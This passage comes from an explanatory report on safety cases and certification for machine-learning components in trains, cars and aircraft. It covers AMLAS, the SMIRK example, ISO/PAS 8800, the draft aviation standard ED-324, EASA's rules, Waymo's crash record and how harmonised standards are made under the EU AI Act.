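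Experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies raised practical objections to the proposal in discussions with ExamAI. Suppliers would have to reveal trade secrets to the manufacturers who build on their cases. Few people know both safety engineering and data science. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper to audit.

The most serious objection for certification is that two auditors may reach different verdicts on the same safety case, because there are no objective criteria for accepting it. A certificate attests that a product fulfils stated requirements, but if the verdict depends on the auditor, the certificate is closer to an expert opinion.

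### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for building such a case comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a part of the safety argument, and provides GSN templates with placeholders for these parts. The method is mainly for models that developers train on labelled data and then freeze, like the train detector.

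| Stage | Main outputs besides the argument | On the train detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | How often it may miss a person, given the rest of the train |
| 2. Safety requirements for the model | Performance and robustness requirements; results of their validation | In how many images, and in what light, it must report a person |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification; three separate data sets; a log of how they were made; validation results | Staged approaches for training, internal tests and verification |
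| 4. Learning | The model; a development log; internal test results | The weights and the reasons for choosing this network |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the developers never used, and proofs where possible; a record of the method | Tests by a separate team |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about the hardware and surroundings; integration test results | Tests on the train's own computer |

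The whole argument assumes, as Hawkins and colleagues state, that the safety analysis of the complete system has identified the right requirements for the component. AMLAS also does not specify what level of risk is acceptable.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how a safety target becomes a numerical requirement for a self-driving car that has to recognise stop signs. The engineers decide how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs along that distance to get an acceptable miss rate per sign, and consider how many images of each sign the car needs. They then require the car to detect the sign correctly in 95% of images within 80 metres.

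Like the train detector's accuracy, this average could hide one sign in twenty that the network never recognises. Paterson and colleagues then combine the limits for missed signs, false detections and position errors into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. This makes such failures even harder to see. The supplier has to show that a detector with this score meets all three limits, but the score can stay high when the detector fails to meet one of them.

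The data requirements follow from six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, each with three or four levels. These give up to 1,728 combinations, and the data must represent every viable one. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise metrics and how to justify the data requirements as open questions. An assessor who uses AMLAS will therefore know where to look for the justification of each number, but that justification may be weak.

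### SMIRK, a complete public example

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system for cars that exists only in a simulator. They published the code, the images and all 34 documents that AMLAS requires. SMIRK's ODD is a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks whether it is a pedestrian. A second learned model, the safety cage, then rejects unfamiliar images so that the car does not brake for objects such as traffic cones.

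A team from another company tested the finished component on images that the developers had not used:

| Requirement | Network alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| At least 93% accuracy within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1 false detections per 100 images within 80 m | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

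Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements, but the network with its safety cage fails the requirement in the last row as written. The written requirement allows 1%, while the test report uses a limit of 3%. Publication made this mismatch easy to find, which is a good argument for safety cases, but the mismatch reflects poorly on the review of this one.

The safety cage also has a weakness that is not visible in the averages. It added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the only adult man in the verification images, a road worker. The network recognised him almost every time, but the cage, which had been trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, rejected him as unfamiliar. Once the cage rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter and leaves the braking to the driver. The published log of known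 errors covers distant children and partly hidden people, but not the road worker.

The 93% in the first row comes from an illustrative requirement in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was feasible for SMIRK, but their rationale does not derive it from an acceptable number of collisions. A supplier under time pressure could easily adopt any number printed in a standard in the same way.

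The tests of the complete system used 25 of 2,430 possible pedestrian scenarios, enough to cover every pair of conditions. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two, because those scenarios began with the person only 20 and 15 metres ahead. Both count as passes because the acceptance rule required only that SMIRK brake. Passing all 25 shows only that the failure rate is below about 12%. The 208,884 verification images are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they show only three different people.

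Borg and colleagues learned that their network saw few examples of things that are not pedestrians, because the simulator contained only what they had put there. Team members also struggled with the test scores, because a pedestrian the network found could count as a false detection if the box it drew overlapped too little with the correct one.

The industrial partners were so reluctant, for liability reasons, to be associated with a safety claim that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what. This is tolerable for a research prototype, but an assessor needs to know who made each judgement and whether that person was competent to make it.

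### Three claims for the train detector

The same translation can be tried on the train. The table turns one general recommendation each on data, robustness and explainability into a claim that someone could refute. An asterisk marks every value that the general standards do not supply. An "approach" is a staged run of the train towards a person on the track. The detector passes an approach if it reports the person in at least three* of the last ten images taken while the train can still stop.

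| | Data | Robustness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Test data should include all reasonable variations of each hazardous scenario (TR 5469) | A stability criterion must state the inputs, the outputs and the expected property (ISO/IEC 24029-2) | The supplier should document whether explanations are correct (TR 5469) |
| Claim | The test set contains at least 20* different people for each of 54* combinations of light, posture, clothing and weather | Every approach that the detector passes, it also passes when all images are up to 25* grey levels brighter or darker | Covering the area that a heat map marks removes the detection in at least 90%* of images |
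| Test | A program counts the people in the filming log; an outsider compares 60* approaches with the log | Run every approach at each brightness setting | Cover the marked area in 300* images, then an unmarked area of equal size |
| Acceptance rule | No combination has fewer than 20* people, and the outsider finds no error | No* approach changes from pass to fail | The detection disappears in at least 279 images, and in at most 15* with the unmarked area covered |
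| Assumption | No other property of a person matters much to the detector | The change in light affects all pixels equally | The covering patch does not itself confuse the network |

The unmarked numbers are calculated. For example, with 279 successes in 300, the supplier can be 95%* confident that the true share is at least 90%.

TR 5469's questions about test data lead to 216 kinds of scene. One approach passes through all four distances, so these reduce to the 54 combinations. Testing each combination with 20 people requires 1,080 approaches, which take 54 days at 20 a day. A camera stores whole grey levels, so the robustness test has only 51 versions of each image to check, including the original. The computer can process every version of every image in about 15 hours, so the test needs no proof tool.

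Different people have to supply the missing values:

| Value | Who must supply it |
|---|---|
| 54 combinations | The supplier's hazard analysis, with the operator's records of who gets onto the line |
| 20 people per combination | The supplier, from trials that show when additional people stop revealing new kinds of miss |
| 60 approaches to recheck | The assessor; 60 without an error limit the share of wrong entries to about 5% |
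| 25 grey levels | The operator and the camera maker, from measurements along the line |
| Three of ten images | The designers of the brake controller, who know how many reports it needs |
| No lost approach | The safety engineers, from the miss rate that the SIL allows |
| 90%, 300 images and 15 exceptions | The supplier and the assessor, by agreement |
| 95% confidence | The certification body, ideally the same for all suppliers |

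Most of these values have some basis in the railway, but the explainability thresholds do not, because no hazard analysis can show whether heat maps have to be right 90% or 99% of the time. The explainability claim therefore belongs in a minor part of the argument, where it supports the statement that the supplier had a working method of looking for false cues, such as orange vests.

Writing down the assumptions also shows how narrow a claim is. The robustness claim covers a badly exposed camera image. It doesn't cover dusk, which affects some pixels more than others, so the supplier also needs footage of the approaches at dusk.

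The three claims together do not establish the main claim. If the detector passed all 1,080 approaches, and the mix of approaches matched that on the line, it would miss fewer than about one person in 360. With ten obstacles a year, that miss rate would be low enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2.

### Reviewers and confidence numbers

An assessor can check an argument only if each piece of evidence specifies the exact model weights, data and operational design domain it applies to. Someone other than the developers then has to look for errors. Borg and colleagues held two formal inspections, in which reviewers worked alone before comparing their findings. The overlap between reviewers' findings can be used to estimate how many faults they missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults in a safety case, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's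 faults, so their 15 faults are probably about half of the total, which would be about 30. The two lists contain 25 different faults, so about five remain undiscovered.

This method estimates how many faults the reviewers missed, but it assumes that they work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. It also cannot show whether a case with no known faults is good enough. Auditors disagree about this, and ExamAI found no way to resolve the disagreement. The Zenzic framework, a published procedure for assessing safety cases, defines how to carry out the assessment but not when to accept the result.

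Some researchers would replace the auditor's judgement with a calculation that assigns a degree of confidence to each claim and combines the results. Adler and Klaes quote a review of these techniques that found "no plausible justification for relying on one of these techniques" when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

SMIRK's safety case depends on 34 documents. Suppose each is 99% likely to be sound. The chance that all of them are sound is 71% if their errors are independent, 99% if the errors all have one cause, such as an unrealistic simulator, and 66% in the worst case. The result depends mostly on how the errors are related, which nobody has measured, and the range of possible results widens as a case includes more documents.

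### Confirmation bias and Assurance 2.0

A team that sets out to show its product is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, made this criticism of safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). In 2006, for example, a British Nimrod military patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

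Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby replied to such criticism in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They keep the safety case but require its writers to record "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. The writers must refute each defeater, change the product, or openly accept the remaining doubt. They must also ask whether a piece of evidence would look different if the claim were false.

Asking this question shows why the orange vests are a problem. If everyone wears one, 300 passed approaches cannot show whether the detector recognises people or vests. If a detector that relies on vests misses 20% of people in grey coats, it would pass all of 20 approaches with such people only about 1% of the time. Passing those 20 is therefore better evidence that the detector recognises people than passing the 300.

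Assurance 2.0 does not remove the bias altogether, because the people writing the safety case may record only the doubts they can answer. An independent reviewer should therefore be able to add defeaters. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have also begun to use language models to suggest them. This seems safer than having a language model write the case itself, because an unfounded doubt does no harm.

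Some doubts can be resolved only once the system is in service. Adler and Klaes propose attaching measured indicators to claims and assumptions. On the railway, if each train is assumed to meet ten obstacles a year, a fleet of 100 should meet 1,000. If the trains record 2,000, the detector is allowed to miss only half as large a share of them, and the supplier has to revisit the safety case even though the detector has not changed.

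Hazards can also be missing from the original analysis. Paterson and colleagues give an example from an AMLAS case for a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. In use, the system could correctly classify a sample as cancer but mark too little of the diseased tissue. The designers had not foreseen this hazard, so they had to reconsider the hazard analysis at the start of the argument.

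### Generative models and spoken instructions

Newer kinds of AI make these arguments harder to support. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases rely on a precise specification, components whose behaviour engineers understand, and a justification that stays valid until the next design change. Generative models don't meet these conditions. Developers discover some of the models' abilities only after training, and the models' behaviour changes with the wording of a request. There may be no correct answer to compare an output with. An outside company may also update the model without telling the system's owner.

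The train detector has only some of these problems. It lacks a full specification, but its weights are fixed, and the filming log records whether a person was on the track. The older argument structure of claims, tests and data therefore still works for it. That structure would no longer work if the train sent its images to a model hosted by another company, because a product certificate has to specify a version.

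Lee and colleagues note that when no correct answers exist, evaluators often argue by comparison, for instance that the AI is no worse than the existing system. This resembles the GAMAB principle on railways, but in many cases nobody formally certified the existing system. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a wrong output costs money or makes the evaluation unfair but does not injure anyone, so it does not test the approach on functional safety.

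Yu and colleagues examine cars that drive using both camera images and spoken or written instructions. Earlier argument patterns, including those in AMLAS, trace hazards to errors of perception or prediction. But one of these cars might correctly detect a pedestrian behind it and still reverse because the passenger told it to. Yu and colleagues add two patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting safe ones. They apply both to SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator, and divide the argument into nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing.

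The patterns put the new hazard in the right place, but the claims beneath them will be hard to test. The instruction "stop" may be safe at a kerb but dangerous on a level crossing, and passengers can phrase any instruction in countless ways. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and malicious wording to future work. One of their reasons for accepting safe instructions, that the car would otherwise collect too many penalty points in the simulator, comes from the benchmark rather than from a hazard analysis.

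Nobody can say what full test coverage would be when users can speak freely, but a manufacturer could avoid much of this difficulty by restricting the language to a fixed set of commands. Ten commands in nine situations would give 90 combinations, which testers could count and cover as they would the 54 on the railway.

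## Has any industry certified a learned component?

A safety case leads to a certificate only when an assessor accepts it, and the certificate's value depends on what it covers. By December 2026, certifiers had issued certificates for development processes, engineering tools and low-risk products that involve AI. None of the certificates described here covers a learned component in a safety function at a stated integrity level. Certifiers do not publish every certificate they issue, so an unpublished one of this kind may exist.

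### What certifiers have examined

In August 2026 TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certification to ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for AI safety in road vehicles. It covers the management processes at the product development and research centre of Dongfeng, a Chinese state-owned car maker. An assessor therefore found the centre's procedures for developing AI suitable, but did not certify that any Dongfeng network recognises pedestrians.

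Computer&Automation's *AI Tool for Safety Engineering* describes another certificate, for a development environment. Neuron Automation's Smart Engineer provides AI support for projects up to SIL 3 and is certified for tool class T3, which IEC 61508 uses for tools whose output can end up in the safety software, such as compilers. If the AI helps an engineer write a conventional program, reviewers can still read that program line by line, so SIL 3 here does not apply to a learned component.

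The closest candidate for a real product certificate is an aviation camera system that detects other aircraft, developed by the company Daedalean. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported in June that Daedalean was seeking approval from the US and European authorities for an aeroplane version, PilotEye, and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista. Daedalean was aiming for development assurance level (DAL) C, the third strictest of five levels. The authorities had completed two of four audits, and AIN expected certification by the end of the year. In October 2025, the pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as going through certification. PilotEye backs up existing traffic-avoidance systems by warning pilots of birds, gliders and parachutes, and pilots can still look for these themselves if it fails to warn them.

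| Object | Kind of object | Examined by | Document and level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dongfeng's development centre | Management processes | TÜV Rheinland | ISO/PAS 8800; no level for any function | Certified in August 2026 |
| Smart Engineer | Development tool | An unnamed certifier | Tool class T3, for projects up to SIL 3 | Certified |
| PilotEye and Ailumina Vista | Products with a learned component | US and European aviation authorities | DAL C | PilotEye still in certification in October 2025 |

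### ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Car makers need three documents for a learned component. ISO 26262, which evolved from IEC 61508, covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise without a malfunction, either because the function isn't good enough for the situation or because someone misuses it in a foreseeable way. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements both standards with requirements for AI.

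Under IEC 61508, a network that always misses a person in a grey coat at dusk has a systematic failure. A car engineer would call the same error a functional insufficiency and analyse it under ISO 21448. The classification matters because the two road standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, rate risk differently. ISO 26262 combines the severity of the harm, the driver's exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. It assigns an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM" (quality management), which means that ordinary quality control is enough. ISO 21448 does not include exposure at this stage. If a hazard can injure someone and is not generally controllable, the developer has to assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

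Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, show how large the gap between the two can be in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. Their example is a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. A learned module decides whether the car is on one. If it mistakes a similar road next to the motorway for the motorway, the car could offer hands-off driving and, once the driver accepts, leave its lane and hit something.

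Abbaspour and colleagues rate the severity as S2 (severe injuries, survival probable), the exposure as E2 (low) and the controllability as C2 (normally controllable). ISO 26262 rates this combination QM, so a supplier who followed only that standard would build the module without any safety requirements. ISO 21448, however, requires an assessment of the remaining risk for the same severity and controllability ratings.

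### From a hazard to requirements for the network

ISO/PAS 8800 recommends several sources for the safety requirements of an AI system, including the analysis of the whole vehicle, a list of desirable properties, and weaknesses that appear in operation. Abbaspour and colleagues work through them for the motorway module. These are some of their results:

| Source | Requirement |
|---|---|
| SOTIF analysis of the vehicle | Combine at least satellite positioning, camera and radar |
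| Robustness | Lose less than 1% accuracy when the position is wrong by up to 5 metres |
| Reliability | Classify at least 99% of cases correctly, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Absence of bias | Keep accuracy within 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads |
| Safety analysis of the AI system | Compute a confidence score five times a second; if it falls below 0.80, alert the driver and slow down within 100 milliseconds |
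| Weaknesses in operation | Check the calibration of the sensors every ten minutes |
| Measures outside the vehicle | Update the map every 24 hours |

Anyone could test these requirements, which is a clear advance on the advice in TR 5469. But the two halves of the reliability requirement are inconsistent. At five per second, the module makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours, so 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors, while the other half of the requirement allows only one.

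Neither half follows from a risk target either. Abbaspour and colleagues mention 10⁻⁶ undesired events per kilometre as a possible target. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one in 1,000 kilometres. The module would therefore meet the target only if at most one false classification in a thousand led to an undesired event, and the paper does not estimate that share. Abbaspour and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept. They propose to measure the remaining risk in tests and tighten the thresholds, for instance from 0.80 to 0.85, until the vehicle meets its target.

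ISO/PAS 8800 also addresses the missing specification by calling for two-way links between each safety requirement and the data requirements. For the train, the developer would have to link "recognise people in dark clothing at dusk" to a stated set of images, and link each set of images to a requirement. An assessor could then find the gap left by the orange vests before any test. The developer needs a new approval before releasing a changed AI system.

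TÜV Rheinland, which sells audits against ISO/PAS 8800, says that evidence structured according to the standard may also help with vehicle type approval and product liability.

### Waymo's operating record

Most evidence about learned components in road vehicles comes from driving. Ullrich and colleagues describe how companies such as Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi business, began with simulation and then gradually gave their cars more responsibility under the supervision of trained staff. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week in the United States. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026).

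A difference of this size is very unlikely to be chance. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had 1,080 over this distance, compared with about 194 for Waymo's cars. Random variation would then change the 82% reduction by only two or three percentage points in either direction. The larger doubt is whether the human drivers in the comparison drove in the same places and conditions.

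This test is very different from a safety integrity level (SIL). Under the same assumption that the cars averaged 20 miles an hour, they drove for 13.5 million hours and had about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ injury crashes an hour. SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. Human drivers, at 8 × 10⁻⁵, would exceed that limit by much more. Other road users cause some of these crashes, and a SIL applies to one safety function rather than a whole car, so the figures don't establish whether Waymo's cars could meet a SIL. But they show how a system can satisfy the GAMAB principle by being far safer than what it replaces and still have no prospect of a SIL certificate based on its record.

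An average such as the 82% can also be accurate and still give little warning of particular hazards. According to Fortune, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November 2026 California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. This was a systematic failure, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same place.

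Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them still without a fix (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Recalls show that the company and the authorities find faults and act on them, but they do so after the public has encountered the faults, and a certifier is supposed to find them earlier. The freeway ban was similar to a certification restriction, since California in effect removed freeways from the operational design domain (ODD) and left city streets in it.

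The 270 million miles also accumulated over years of software changes, so they are weaker evidence for the current version. Ullrich and colleagues recommend regular updates outside the vehicle, followed by regular checks similar to Germany's periodic vehicle inspection.

### Aviation's draft standard

Aviation committees have taken a more cautious course and excluded whatever they do not yet know how to assure. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard since 2019. It has two numbers, ARP6983 and ED-324, and applies to equipment in aircraft and in air traffic control. A presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), limits the first issue in three ways:

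- Developers must train the model on examples with known answers (supervised learning).
- The model must not adapt after training.
- The function must not need a level stricter than DAL C, or the equivalent levels for air traffic control.

Engineers first carry out the usual hazard assessment for the aircraft. If it results in DAL A or B, they cannot use the standard. On large aircraft, DAL C covers failures with major but not fatal effects, which may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. That limit equals the upper limit of SIL 1. If a train's detector misses a person, the train can kill them, so under aviation's rule the network could not perform this function alone.

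To deal with the loss of traceability in a trained model, the committee defines a "machine learning constituent", which contains one or more models, the data processing they need to run, and the hardware or software that implements them. Existing aviation standards still apply to everything outside the constituent. The constituent itself is developed in a W-shaped life cycle, which joins two of the V-shaped life cycles used in conventional engineering. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on hardware for neural networks, the first V covers design and validation, and the second covers implementation and verification on the target hardware.

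For the train, the first V would end with a network that passes its tests in the laboratory. The second would end with the converted network running on the train's computer, where tests would show any accuracy lost in the conversion.

Two statements in the presentation seem to conflict. It says that a deployed model, like other software, "is either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with meeting performance thresholds and accepting some errors. These statements agree only if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds, even though it gets some inputs wrong. Engineers rarely use the word that way for a conventional program. The approach is easier to accept at DAL C, where another system or a pilot can usually make up for an error.

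The standard, ED-324, is late. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, brought about 1,800 comments, and the committee then hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of what would be needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in June 2027, as are the worked use cases. Daedalean started certification before any of these were ready, so the authorities had to settle the criteria for its product without them.

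### The European aviation regulator

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) helped shape this approach. It developed the W-shaped cycle with Daedalean in a joint report, which EASA calls a first major step towards "learning assurance". The industry standard is meant to become a recognised means of complying with EASA's rules, which are also unfinished.

The rules depend on how much the AI does. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists people. At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight. At Level 3, it can operate with little or no human intervention. An emergency brake that acts on a neural network's output with nobody in the cab would come closest to Level 3.

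| Document | Status | Kinds of AI it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARP6983 / ED-324, first issue | Draft | Supervised learning, frozen before use, up to DAL C | Unsupervised and reinforcement learning; learning in service; DAL A and B |
| EASA's first proposed rules | Comments closed in March 2026; replies outstanding in September | Supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI; Level 3 |
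| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | It is guidance, not a rule |

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* sets out the limits of the proposed rules, and EASA describes the additions in the concept paper. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

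Developers often train out-of-distribution detectors without labels, using unsupervised learning. EASA's proposed rules would cover detectors trained this way, but suppliers could not use the first issue of ED-324 to show compliance.

EASA's treatment of tools is more settled in principle. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without checking it, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. A pilot who receives hundreds of correct warnings may stop checking them, so the applicant has to show that the human's oversight role is realistic.

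*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ended in 2024, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### Railways

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, engineers at Alstom, report that the railway industry uses AI only outside safety-critical functions. Their examples are neural networks that help predict faults in track circuits and points, and image classifiers that find defects in wheel treads. If one of these misses a defect, conventional inspections and protective systems are still in place. The engineers find no clear way for a safety-critical AI system to comply, and they call for certification frameworks specific to railways.

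They also believe that aerospace and car companies are further ahead, with AI already in safety-critical systems and explicit requirements to support it. Both industries are further ahead on requirements, although aviation's are still a draft and stop at DAL C. The Dongfeng and PilotEye cases show that it is much less clear whether they are ahead on certificates.

Driverless rail systems already carry 25 million people a day, according to *Safety First*, a presentation on certifying AI for rail transit (Lauthier, 2026). Metros can do without a learned detector because they run on closed tracks. An open railway has level crossings, several operators and many kinds of train, so something has to take over the driver's job of watching the line. The invented suburban train lies between these two cases because its track is fenced but people can climb over the fence.

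Lauthier considers AI "exceptionally difficult to certify" at SIL 3 and SIL 4 without extensive additional controls. The preferred solution is an AI system that only advises, for instance on when to accelerate and brake, under a SIL 4 train protection system. Like the other conventional monitors, train protection cannot detect a person on the track.

Lauthier also proposes diverse redundant channels, but notes that the logic that chooses between them then becomes safety-critical. The certified computing platforms for vital railway functions do not yet support AI, so Lauthier suggests looking at car platforms certified for ASIL D. Such a certificate would cover the chip and its basic software, but not the neural network.

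The two accounts differ on the railway software standard. In Lauthier's summary, EN 50128 was for deterministic behaviour, and its successor, EN 50716, addresses learned behaviour and probabilistic outputs. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also cite EN 50716, but conclude that current standards do not fully address the problems of AI. Both can be right if the newer standard refers to machine learning without specifying how a supplier can reach a given SIL. The older objection that railway software rules advise against AI is therefore weaker, but a supplier who cites EN 50716 still has to make its own safety argument.

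German researchers have worked on parts of such an argument, including the safe.trAIn project's list of safety concerns, the retraining process of Zeller and colleagues, and the redundant freight train detector of Gleirscher and colleagues. European railways are developing OCORA, a reference architecture for onboard control and signalling equipment. Its modules have standard interfaces, so an operator could in principle replace a detector without redesigning the rest of the train. These projects supply methods and designs that a certificate would need.

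Railways cannot easily rely on a driving record as evidence of safety, as Waymo does, either. Lauthier points out that car makers can use data from a large fleet, while railways buy trains in small, customised batches. At an average of 50 km/h, the 100 trains in the earlier example would cover about 15.5 million miles a year. They would need more than 17 years to match Waymo's 270 million miles, with a driver in every cab and no change to the network.

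### Industrial machinery

For machinery, Ullrich and colleagues list ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on what machine learning means for the general machine safety standard. Because it is a technical report, it contains no requirements. TR 5469 helps with AI in a machine's safety functions but, according to DIN's summary, not with using AI to make the machine inherently safe.

TÜV SÜD has introduced a voluntary test mark for low-risk AI. Its first uses are energy-saving algorithms for automatic sliding doors and autonomous transport vehicles in warehouses. The company presents the mark as a way to build trust where the law requires no test. A mark on a warehouse vehicle is not equivalent to a SIL for the function that stops the vehicle in front of a person.

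### What the sector documents took and what they added

The road specification, ISO/PAS 8800, could draw on the general report, TR 5469, because it came out most of a year later. The specification is dated 2024, and the survey by Ullrich and colleagues, which appeared on 15 November 2024, still lists it as a draft. A table in Pavlitska and colleagues wrongly dates it to 2022, two years before TR 5469. The table also gives 2022 for ISO/IEC TR 24029, whose first part dates from 2021.

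Ullrich and colleagues found in their survey that car standards neglected data and the life cycle, but they wrote it before ISO/PAS 8800 was available. That specification addresses much of their criticism by including a data life cycle and rules for changes after release.

Pavlitska and colleagues tabulate which documents address five weaknesses of neural networks: generalisation, explainability, plausibility, robustness and efficiency. ISO 26262 addresses none of them. TR 5469 addresses generalisation, explainability and robustness, and ISO 21448 addresses generalisation, plausibility and robustness. Only UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, addresses all five. The table marks ISO/PAS 8800 for generalisation, efficiency and robustness, although the accompanying text also lists explainability. A mark shows only that a document deals with a weakness, not whether it gives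 a warning or sets a numerical limit.

A comparison of what the documents do with a learned component is more informative:

| Matter | TR 5469 | ISO/PAS 8800 | ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing specification | Describes the problem and advises on data | Links each safety requirement to data requirements | Sets requirements for performance and data quality at system level |
| Boundary of the learned part | Divides a component into technology elements | Separates the AI system from the rest of the vehicle | Defines the machine learning constituent |
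| Strictest level | No link to SILs | Comes from the ISO 26262 analysis | DAL C |
| Learning in service | Only where the AI cannot affect the safety function | New approval after each change | Excluded |

ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 describe the same problem and cover several of the same properties, such as robustness and generalisation. ISO/PAS 8800, the road specification, adds a connection to severity, controllability and the acceptance criteria of ISO 21448. Aviation seems to have needed the general AI documents much less. Its draft builds on the existing standards for aircraft systems, software and hardware, and EASA developed the W-shaped cycle in its own work with a manufacturer.

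### A common base or sector standards only?

Supporters of a common base can point out that the same network architecture may detect people from a car, a warehouse robot and a train, and that the questions about labels, test data and drift hardly change. If each industry invented its own terms, a supplier would have to produce the same evidence three times. Small industries would suffer most, which is why Lauthier, like Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, wants railways to borrow from others. EASA makes a similar case to authorities in Asia and the Pacific, where it sees more value in common questions, terms and expectations of evidence than in a single regulatory model. Committees already put considerable effort into such work. Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 standards under development around AI safety and automated driving, and about a quarter came from the joint AI committee of ISO and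 IEC.

The argument for sector standards is that how much evidence is enough depends on who can get hurt, who can intervene and what the industry has accepted before. Car and aviation rules, for example, would treat the train detector very differently. Under ISO 26262, the car standard, a collision with a person has the highest severity, S3. Nobody in the train can prevent it, so its controllability is C3, the worst class. Ten obstacles a year count as low exposure, E2. The result is ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels, and a car maker could develop the network under ISO/PAS 8800. In aviation, a failure that can kill leads to a level above DAL C, so the draft standard would exclude the network.

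Industries can reasonably require different levels of evidence for the same task. Car makers reduce the level when a dangerous situation is rare, while aviation sets it mainly by the worst credible effect of a failure. A general standard that fixed one level for "detecting people" would conflict with the method of at least one of these industries. It could still define what counts as a missed person, how to separate test images from training images and how to report a miss rate. The railway would then have to decide which miss rate to accept, and no railway standard yet gives a figure for a learned detector.

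## What do the law and the certifiers accept?

No railway standard gives a miss rate for a learned detector, and the EU's AI Act, the most detailed law on AI in products, sets no failure rates in its requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and these requirements, in Articles 9 to 15, cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the EU relies on harmonised standards to specify what that means in practice.

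### How a standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard for the AI Act goes through six steps:

1. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC. The European Commission lists ten subjects in its request, from risk management to conformity assessment.
2. A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the draft. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not take part in the drafting.
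3. The national standards bodies comment on the draft in an enquiry and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks whether the finished standard matches the Act.
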